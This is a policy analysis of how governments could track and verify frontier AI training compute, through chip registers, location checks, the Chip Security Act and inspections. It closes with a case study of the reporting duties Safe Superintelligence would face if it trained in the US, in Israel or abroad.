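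Splitting a training run across eight sites means dealing with eight landlords and eight power contracts, and many more people could reveal it. Even SpaceX reportedly had trouble linking data centers it owned. Splitting a run is therefore probably more attractive to a lab that already has several sites than to one that only wants to hide the run. A rule based on total training operations would still cover the run, but someone has to report the total. To calculate its own figure, a regulator would have to count every chip the company controls, wherever the chips are.

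### A register of chips

A chip register, such as the international one that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would supply that figure. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS take a step toward a national register by using its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner.

A full register could start with the chip maker, which would give each chip a unique identity and report its first buyer. Whenever a chip changed hands, the seller and the buyer would each report the transfer and the chip's new site. The holder would also report any chips it moved, scrapped or lost. The registrar would add up the chips at each site and in each corporate group, then look more closely at any group with enough chips for a very large training run.

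Because seller and buyer report separately, the registrar can compare their accounts. This gives it some of the outside evidence that a cloud company's bill would provide if the lab rented its computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. A registrar could therefore also check chip makers' reports against TSMC's output, although it would need other sources for chips from Chinese factories.

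A register would have to include whoever operates the chips as well as their legal owner, which may be only a financing company.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because a register that began in 2027 would need a one-time declaration from everyone who already held a large number, and some holders would have reasons not to declare them. If the register missed just 1 percent of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, a lab with all the missing chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 88 days.

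A register would also miss smuggled chips with convincing paperwork, and it would not show how the holder used the registered chips. A data center could correctly register 10,000 chips and then rent them to anyone with an internet connection.

Owners would worry that the register could expose sensitive information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff," in which even a cluster's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of overseeing compute. This objection is weaker for the largest sites, because Epoch AI already publishes their addresses and approximate sizes, but stronger for smaller sites missing from public lists and for any record of which lab uses which building. A registrar could reduce the damage from a leak by publishing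 only totals and storing owners' names separately from locations.

The burden on small owners is easier to limit. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls. A university with 200 chips would then not have to report, and chip makers and large distributors would do most of the reporting. But a buyer could stay under the minimum size by buying many small batches through different companies, so the registrar would still need sellers' records of small orders.

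### Reports from owners of large clusters

Owners could report what a register lacks, such as how much of their capacity goes to training and who has access to the weights. The obvious model is the cluster reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A legislature could restore it with a threshold that applies to a corporate group's combined computing power instead of a single site's. This would cover a lab with eight 10 MW data centers. It would also cover companies that use their chips only to serve customers, but they could state that on a short form.

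Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later:

10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

A cluster like Colossus 1 could perform that many operations in two and a half days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the computing used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is a factor of 16 every two years. A threshold that covered only the most advanced models in 2024 would now cover many ordinary ones, yet a lab could reproduce the dangerous abilities of a 2024 model using much less computing than the threshold.

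A regulator can't use one computing-power threshold both to watch the most capable developers and to find anyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability. The threshold should rise with the frontier for the first purpose but fall for the second, and at some point it would cover too many owners to be practical. Reports based on computing power are much better suited to watching the most capable developers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialized models with dangerous capabilities may need little computing power, so such models would need a different kind of rule.

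### How a location check works

A location check tests whether a chip is where the register lists it. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that US authorities have already hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers they consider likely to be diverted. These trackers can help build a criminal case, but hiding them doesn't scale to millions of chips.

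GPS would not work well either. Its signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with a code that proves its identity, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time gives an upper limit on the distance:

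maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away:

300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km

The nearest part of China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in China would need at least 10 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. To fake a nearby location, someone would have to extract the chip's secret identity code and put it in another machine near the server. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects that code.

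*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares timed messages with inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in chips for checking. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged each method on whether its results could be verified, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily regulators could repeat it. They preferred timed messages to the other three, but also want physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

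Location checks are accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is more than the distance between central Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. A check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were training a model on them over the internet. A chip that is switched off or has no outside connection can't respond to the check. Some labs may keep their training clusters offline for security, so regulators could not treat every missing response as evidence of smuggling.

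Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the method does not work on a large scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking proposals before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member of the association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though never in writing.

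Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are at their authorized locations, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia gave no start date. As announced, the requirement applies to cloud providers, so a lab that buys chips for its own use would not have to install the software.

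Nvidia's use of the software shows that a chip maker can collect location data from a large number of chips, but not that the system works when an owner tries to falsify that data. IAPS, a think tank that promoted the idea early, expected in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It still expects location checks to help, mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive.

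### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks for exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the action log on wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

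By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that one of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. None of the three was law on December 5, and the final wording could still change.

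The most detailed recent version of this proposal is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Department could choose among on-site audits, timed location checks, written confirmations from a trusted company and other methods, and could vary the requirements by region and company.

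Huizenga's text would also allow, but not require, the Department to keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and to make anyone involved in the chip's design, sale or transfer abroad supply that information. The record would be close to a register of exported chips. None of the bill's requirements would apply to chips in the United States.

| Who holds the chips | Would the bill apply? | What the Department could learn |
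|---|---|---|
| An American lab, in its own building in Texas | No | Nothing under this bill |
| An American lab, in its own building in Germany | Yes, when it sends the chips there | Location and end user, possibly from the lab's own written confirmations |
| A German lab, in its own building in Germany | Yes, when a supplier sends the chips | Location and end user, through audits or location checks |
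| A foreign lab, for a site it owns in Texas | No | Nothing under this bill |
| Any lab whose chips were abroad before the rule | Probably not, unless the chips move or change hands | Little, unless the Department asks for information for its record |

The German examples show how differently the bill might treat two owners with identical clusters. It would let a US-headquartered company confirm in writing that it can account for all its chips, if it also certifies that it has secure and continuous control over them. Self-certification makes sense in a law against smuggling, since an American lab has little reason to send its chips to China, but it would not give the government an outside check on the lab's computing capacity.

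In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, criticizes the March version of the bill for its long deadlines. That version allowed a year for the first mechanisms, whereas the 2025 bill would have required them within 180 days. Improved mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

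The June text is weaker than the March one in at least one respect. The March version said the final rule would include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, but the June version says only that the rule "may" include it. The June text also lets the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and existing export powers have not dealt with foreign competition from chips the rules don't cover.

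Supporters respond to the concern about competitiveness by arguing that location checks could lead to more exports. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without the checks BIS must either restrict sales broadly or accept widespread smuggling. Huizenga's text reflects the supporters' argument and would have the Department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

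The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost to companies that have to supply information at less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That figure leaves out the cost of adding security mechanisms to chips that need an export license, because license conditions do not legally count as mandates, so exporters may pay much more than the estimate suggests.

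### Inspections

Inspections are the most direct way to check a private cluster. An inspector can count chips, read their identity numbers, compare them with a register and look at the power meter. Checking every chip is unnecessary. If 5 percent of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the owner can't prepare for it. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move hardware before the auditors arrived. Identity numbers would at least prevent an owner from filling empty racks with borrowed chips, which Nvidia's disputed count of Megaspeed's servers could not easily rule out.

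An inspector who finds 100,000 chips working at full load can conclude that the lab could train a frontier model. To learn whether it is doing so, the inspector needs the lab's usage logs and someone who can tell whether they are complete. Meter readings help check completeness, because a log that leaves out a month of heavy use will not match the electricity bill.

Legal access is the harder part. The Defense Production Act would let the US government inspect a domestic company's premises and records, but BIS never planned routine visits. Abroad, inspectors depend on the host government or on conditions in an export license. CSET's plan to inspect mainly where location data looks suspicious would make good use of a small staff, but it would not flag a lab whose chips are where they should be.

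### International agreements

A country that counts only its own clusters will worry about what others are building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model. Compute providers would check that a developer had given notice before letting it use a large cluster. The Board considers this technically feasible, but the check has the same weakness as the American cloud proposals, because a lab that owns its cluster has no outside provider to check that it gave notice.

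The Board's other suggestions apply to owners too. Inspectors could fit a cluster with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send their readings off-site. Unlike the chips' own records, these readings would not depend on the owner's software. They could show when a cluster was busy and how much data its chips exchanged, but not what the chips were computing. Rival countries could also jointly build and guard neutral data centers for the most sensitive work.

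Experts disagree widely about more advanced methods that would build checks into the chips. The Board reports that some expect these methods to take tens of millions of dollars and two years before large-scale production could begin, while others think they are impossible. Even if the optimists are right, most of the world's chips would lack the new features for several years, so an early agreement would have to rely on declarations, inspections and records of chip sales.

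The Board also warns that a developer could avoid checks based on chip locations or shipments by renting capacity in another country. To deal with this, members of an agreement would have to count the computing power their labs use abroad as well as the clusters on their own territory. A lab that rents in a country outside the agreement would then have to declare that use to its home government, which might have no foreign records to check it against.

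## A lab split between the United States and Israel: which duties apply

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has staff in California and Israel, so it may have no obvious home government to report to. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a single product, a safe superintelligent AI. It has raised billions of dollars and publishes almost nothing about its research. The rules that apply to it depend partly on where it puts its computers, and it has not disclosed their location.

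### SSI's offices, money and chips

In *Safe Superintelligence*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In, SSI describes itself as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. When SSI moved into a Tel Aviv tower in early 2025, it leased at most half a floor and was mainly recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices*. The company also registered a lien in favor of an Israeli bank, probably in connection with the rent.

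The lien suggests that SSI has some legal presence in Israel, but it doesn't show whether the office is a branch of the American company or a separate subsidiary. The difference matters because a subsidiary could buy chips and sign contracts as an Israeli company.

SSI began as a cloud customer. In April 2025, Google's cloud business announced that it would sell SSI access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that SSI was mainly using TPUs at the time and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in it along with Nvidia. As SSI's cloud provider, Google could keep the usual records of SSI's computing, though it was also SSI's investor and competitor.

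On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and a partnership that gives the lab access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI systems. SSI said the deal would increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but it is $5 billion according to a Reuters report cited in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* (2026).

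The companies also didn't say who will own the machines or where they will be. Sutskever spoke of "having access to a big NVIDIA computer," which hints at renting. But Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), expects SSI to return the money to Nvidia by buying its processors, which would make SSI an owner. Both are weak evidence, and the companies do not appear to have given more details by early December.

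For now, SSI is best treated as a lab that has released nothing, though it may be close to a release. In late August, one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said it would launch its first language model within days, but there was no sign of a public launch by early December. Globes also reported claims that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, but its evidence was a Toronto researcher's post about a model from an unnamed company.

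### How large a training run SSI could pay for

Colossus 1 gives a rough price for a large cluster. By Epoch AI's estimates, it cost about $47,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At this price, the reported investment would buy:

$5 billion ÷ ($12.9 billion ÷ 276,000) ≈ 107,000 H100-equivalents

If the cluster ran at 40 percent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

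10^26 FLOP ÷ (107,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or 27 days

Heim and colleagues' more cautious ratio of chips to days gives about 50 days. Either way, SSI could complete several such runs a year. The cluster would have been just large enough to require reporting under Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

This estimate assumes that all the money goes to hardware and the building around it. If SSI spent half of it on electricity, salaries and other costs, the run would take twice as long. SSI could also afford more computing power than estimated, because it had already raised about $7 billion and newer chips tend to deliver more computing power per dollar. If SSI rented chips instead, $5 billion would pay for a similar number for about a year at the price Anthropic agreed with SpaceX in June 2026.

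If 107,000 H100-equivalents is ten times what SSI had before the deal, SSI had about 10,700. Those chips would have needed nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, or about 17 months on the cautious ratio. SSI may therefore not have crossed the threshold yet, but it will probably be able to by the summer of 2027.

SSI may not need enough compute to reach the American thresholds. Sutskever has argued that "the age of scaling is ending" and that progress will come from new ideas more than from bigger computers. If SSI could build a very capable model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would fall below the thresholds wherever SSI trained it. The Nvidia deal is some evidence that SSI will need more compute than that, since SSI said it made the deal because its research had become worth scaling.

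Globes also cites outside experts who think SSI's model can update its own weights while it reads a document. This is speculation, but such a model would continue training after release. To apply a rule based on total training operations, SSI and a regulator would have to agree on which later operations to count.

### What gives a state authority over SSI

A state can usually regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. Five facts could give a state this authority over SSI.

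Because SSI is an American company, Congress could require it to report a training run anywhere in the world. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required this of American companies and their foreign branches. An Israeli subsidiary would be an Israeli company, so the United States would have to regulate it mainly through its parent.

The country that hosts the chips has the most practical power over them. Its officials can inspect the building, read the electricity meter and, with a suitable law, shut the cluster down. Enforcing a court order from another country would require the host's help or the company's cooperation.

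A lab's staff matter because officials can question them and they can report wrongdoing. SSI's researchers in Palo Alto give California a practical way to enforce SB 53, even if the chips are overseas. Israel could likewise question the Tel Aviv team about a training run in Texas if an Israeli law required answers.

The United States has authority that Israel lacks because of the chips' origin. Nvidia and Google design their chips in the United States, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to such chips in other countries. But these rules do not generally require an American lab to report what it trains.

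Finally, a country can regulate a model that a company sells there. The EU AI Act would reach SSI this way, but only after SSI releases a model.

The United States therefore has authority over SSI through the company itself, its Palo Alto staff and its chips, wherever the cluster is located. Israel has authority through the Tel Aviv office and would gain much more if SSI put the cluster in Israel. Neither country has a law that requires SSI to report a large training run.

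### Sending chips to Israel

Israel has an unusual position in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts it in two country groups: D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and A:6, which gets more favorable treatment under some rules. Israel is not in D:5, the group under a US arms embargo.

Both listings became important in November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's new chip controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Only Israel and Cyprus benefited from this exclusion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023). An Israeli company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips without a license,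 unless its parent was in China or another restricted country.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended this. The Jewish Press (2025) reported that Israel was among about 120 countries that faced national caps. The ordinary cap of about 49,900 H100s over three years was less than half the size of the cluster SSI could now afford.

SSI might have avoided the cap by getting approved status as an American company. But companies with the broadest approval could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country in Israel's group. If SSI had 107,000 H100-equivalents in total, it could have put at most about 7,500 in Israel.

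BIS enforced the license requirement only for buyers with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. Other Israeli buyers needed no license in practice.

Their position is slightly less certain after November 19, 2026. The rule that took effect that day restored the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so it is exempt from those requirements only if the old exclusion for A:6 countries also returned.

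The exclusion has probably returned. It was part of the earlier requirements, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the five countries it was adding because of smuggling risks, it did not mention Israel. SSI can therefore probably build a cluster in Israel without an export license or the monthly reports that BIS requires for American companies' chips in the five countries. Without the exclusion, SSI's supplier would need a license to ship chips to Tel Aviv, and BIS would learn about the site from the application.

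### Sharing technology with the Tel Aviv office

The EAR also cover controlled technology, meaning the information someone needs to develop, make or use a controlled item. If SSI emails such information from Palo Alto to Tel Aviv, that is an export to Israel. If an engineer shows it to a foreign colleague in Palo Alto, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

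These rules probably have little effect on most of SSI's work, because new training methods and ordinary training code are not normally on the list of technology that needs a license for Israel. The partnership with Nvidia needs more care, because the two companies plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. If Nvidia shares unpublished details of a chip's design, SSI will have to check who may see them and in which office.

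Israeli citizens would probably benefit from Israel's exclusion, which applied to the technology for advanced chips as well as the chips. A Chinese citizen at either office could be a harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes deemed exports from its controls on certain chipmaking equipment. But when the bureau issued the 2023 chip rules, it asked for comments on deemed exports, a topic the rules had not fully addressed, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). SSI would have to look at the exact technology and the employee's citizenship.

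Researchers in Tel Aviv could also log in to a cluster in the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS's old position, that such remote use is not an export, holds only if the foreign users receive no code, license key or controlled technology. AI researchers usually handle code, so SSI might not meet all these conditions. Even then, it would need a license only if the code was controlled for export to Israel, which is unlikely for ordinary training software.

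SSI can also copy a finished model's weights to Tel Aviv, because BIS has withdrawn its export control on the weights of large closed models. The Commerce Department could still require a license before any foreign person used the model, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. That could prevent most of the Tel Aviv team from using SSI's own model. But officials would need some reason to act, and SSI has no general duty to tell them that the model exists.

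### Israeli law

Israel has no general AI law like the EU's. In December 2023, its innovation and justice ministries published a policy that favored separate rules for each sector, and voluntary standards where those would be enough. Under this approach, the health ministry handles medical AI and the banking supervisor handles AI in lending. The government has since set up trial programs in education and health, in which companies test AI under guidance from the responsible ministry, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026).

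Regulating by sector makes sense for products, because a health official knows more about hospitals than a general AI regulator would. It works poorly for a lab that trains a general-purpose model and sells nothing. SSI does not treat patients or lend money, so no sector regulator has a clear reason to ask about its training runs.

Israel's export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. The defense ministry licenses military exports under a 2007 law, and the economy ministry licenses most civilian exports that could also have military uses. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, but it largely follows the group's lists for civilian items. These lists include some fast computers but have traditionally had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models.

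SSI's Tel Aviv team would probably not need an Israeli license to send a model to Palo Alto, unless the team had built the model for military use. A model that stayed on a server in Israel would not be an export. Like the EAR, Israel's rules do not apply to training itself.

Israeli data centers also appear to have no general duty to identify customers who train large models or to report training runs. Privacy law requires companies to protect personal data, which could include some of SSI's training data, but its requirements don't depend on computing power. A broad reporting duty would be hard to miss, but the government could have set narrower, unpublished conditions for a particular site for security reasons.

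The Israeli state does monitor who uses its national supercomputer. The Israel Innovation Authority chose the cloud company Nebius to build and run it, and began taking applications in January 2026. The program will allocate 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips over several years at below-market prices, with 70 percent for technology companies and 30 percent for academic research. A company must apply for at least 16 chips, for one to six months. If too many apply, priority goes to those with more innovative technology, better business prospects, greater need for what the chips would add and stronger abilities.

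Under these terms, the Authority knows who applied and how many chips they received, which is some of the information a know-your-customer rule would provide. But the published criteria don't include safety, and the program is much too small for a frontier model. If one company got all 700 chips meant for industry for the full six months, and each did the work of three H100s, it would reach about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by Heim and colleagues' ratio, or 7 percent of the American threshold. SSI can pay for far more computing power elsewhere, so it doesn't need to accept the program's terms.

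### Four places to train

The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to four ways SSI could train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It assumes SSI has no significant revenue and has not released the model. Under SB 53, SSI would then be a frontier developer but not a large one, so its main duty would be to report serious incidents to California.

| Where SSI trains | Reports to US authorities | Reports to other governments | What each state could leave to the other |
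|---|---|---|---|
| On a US cloud | SSI reports serious incidents to California. The cloud company has no general duty to report the run | None known in Israel | Israel could leave the Tel Aviv team's work to the United States, where the company and chips are |
| On its own cluster in the United States | SSI reports serious incidents to California. Nobody has to report the run | None known in Israel | The same as for a US cloud |
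| On chips that an Israeli subsidiary owns in Israel | SSI reports serious incidents to California if it counts as the developer. The supplier probably needs no license and files no monthly reports | No duty to report the run is known in Israel | The United States could see an Israeli company's data center, and Israel an American company's project |
| On a leased cluster in a third country | SSI reports serious incidents to California. Suppliers may need a license or have to report shipments, depending on the country | Depends on the host. In the EU, the data center's owner or operator reports its yearly energy use | The host could leave the lab to the United States, which could leave the site to the host |

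Training on a US cloud would leave the best evidence, because investigators could compare SSI's account of a run with the provider's billing records. If SSI used Google's TPUs, those records would come from an investor in SSI, which is not fully independent but keeps its own accounts. Under a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, Google would have had to report the run if SSI's Israeli subsidiary signed the contract, because the customer would have counted as foreign. The Department never finalized the rule, so Google's duties are the same whichever entity signs.

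If SSI had its own cluster in the United States, only SSI would hold detailed records. Outsiders could still find the building by its power demand, since 107,000 H100-equivalents would need between 87 and 132 MW for computing equipment at the power efficiency of Colossus 1 or the newer Stargate site in Abilene. Nvidia would also know how many systems it had supplied. Nvidia says it had rare access to SSI's research before investing, so it may know more about the lab than any regulator does. But it has a financial interest in SSI's success and no general duty to pass on what it learns.

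A cluster in Israel would raise the question of who the developer is under SB 53. If researchers in Palo Alto started the run on machines owned by SSI's Israeli subsidiary, SSI could hardly deny that it was a developer. If the Tel Aviv team designed and started the run, SSI could argue that only the subsidiary was. California would then struggle to enforce the law except through the American parent.

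Federal officials would have a somewhat easier time, because they could use the Defense Production Act to demand records from the parent. To search the Israeli site, they would need Israel's help. The two countries have a legal assistance treaty, but it covers criminal matters, and a large training run is not in itself a crime in either country.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass with the annual defense bill, could give the U.S. government more information about a lab split this way. The June version would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of advanced chips abroad, including those in Israel, but would not have required a report on the training run.

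A leased cluster abroad could involve three governments. In Germany, the owner or operator would have to report the site's energy use under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, but SSI would have no duties under the AI Act until it put a model on the market. In Japan, SSI's supplier would not need a US license as long as the data center did not also serve Chinese companies above the limit BIS set in November.

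Malaysia is more complicated because it is one of the five countries for which BIS now requires licenses. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion for American companies as covering end users as well as recipients, so a Malaysian owner might avoid the license if SSI were the cluster's only user. The exclusion would then depend on SSI's headquarters being in the United States, which a split lab could find harder to prove than most. ArentFox Schiff noted in 2023 that BIS had used the word "headquartered" in its chip controls without defining it. SSI describes itself as an American company, which would help, but BIS might also ask where SSI's managers work.

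If a foreign data-center company operated the machines, it would have usage records similar to Google's, and it might also have to use Nvidia's location software. That requirement, as Nvidia announced it, would not apply to SSI's own Israeli subsidiary, because the subsidiary would not be a cloud provider. Leasing abroad could therefore leave more evidence than owning a cluster at home.

### Real gaps and mere complexity

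Neither the United States nor Israel requires SSI to report a training run. In all four cases, SSI could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP and keep the model without telling any government.

SSI's split between two countries does not cause this gap, because a lab with one office in Palo Alto and a cluster in Texas could do the same. SSI has also not signed the White House Accord, so unlike the six signatories, it has not promised to hire an outside auditor.

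Many of the remaining rules are complicated but leave no gap in oversight. SSI may need lawyers to classify Nvidia's chip designs, check employees' citizenship and work out which country group applies to Israel, but these questions have answers, and SSI risks penalties if it gets them wrong. SSI easily passes the headquarters test for Chinese-owned companies, since neither the United States nor Israel is in Country Group D:5. Releasing a model would also settle much of the uncertainty. If SSI sold its model in Germany, it would have to notify the European Commission, no matter whether it had trained the model in Texas, Tel Aviv or Malaysia.

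Investors could change SSI's duties more than its choice of location would. If SSI was still worth at least its reported 2025 valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would have bought Nvidia at most about 14 percent of the company. That stake is unlikely to give Nvidia control, so Nvidia's revenue probably would not make SSI a large frontier developer under SB 53. A takeover by a large technology company would make SSI one. SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta, whose revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold.

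The split creates a gap if an Israeli subsidiary both owns the chips and runs the training. The American parent might then deny being the developer and send California no incident reports, and Israel appears to have no similar reporting duty. A court might well reject the parent's argument, especially if managers in Palo Alto had approved the run. But California would first have to learn about the incident, and the people most likely to know about it would be in Tel Aviv.

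Those employees may also have less protection if they speak up. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers, but California employment law mainly covers people who work in California. An Israeli law protects employees who report wrongdoing, though it would help less if the danger came from a training run that broke no Israeli rule.

Theft of the model could also go unreported. Suppose SSI trains a model in the United States and copies the weights to Tel Aviv, where a foreign intelligence service steals them. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Israeli privacy law might require one if the thieves also took personal data, but model weights are not obviously personal data. SSI might therefore have no legal duty to tell either government about the theft, though both would want to know.
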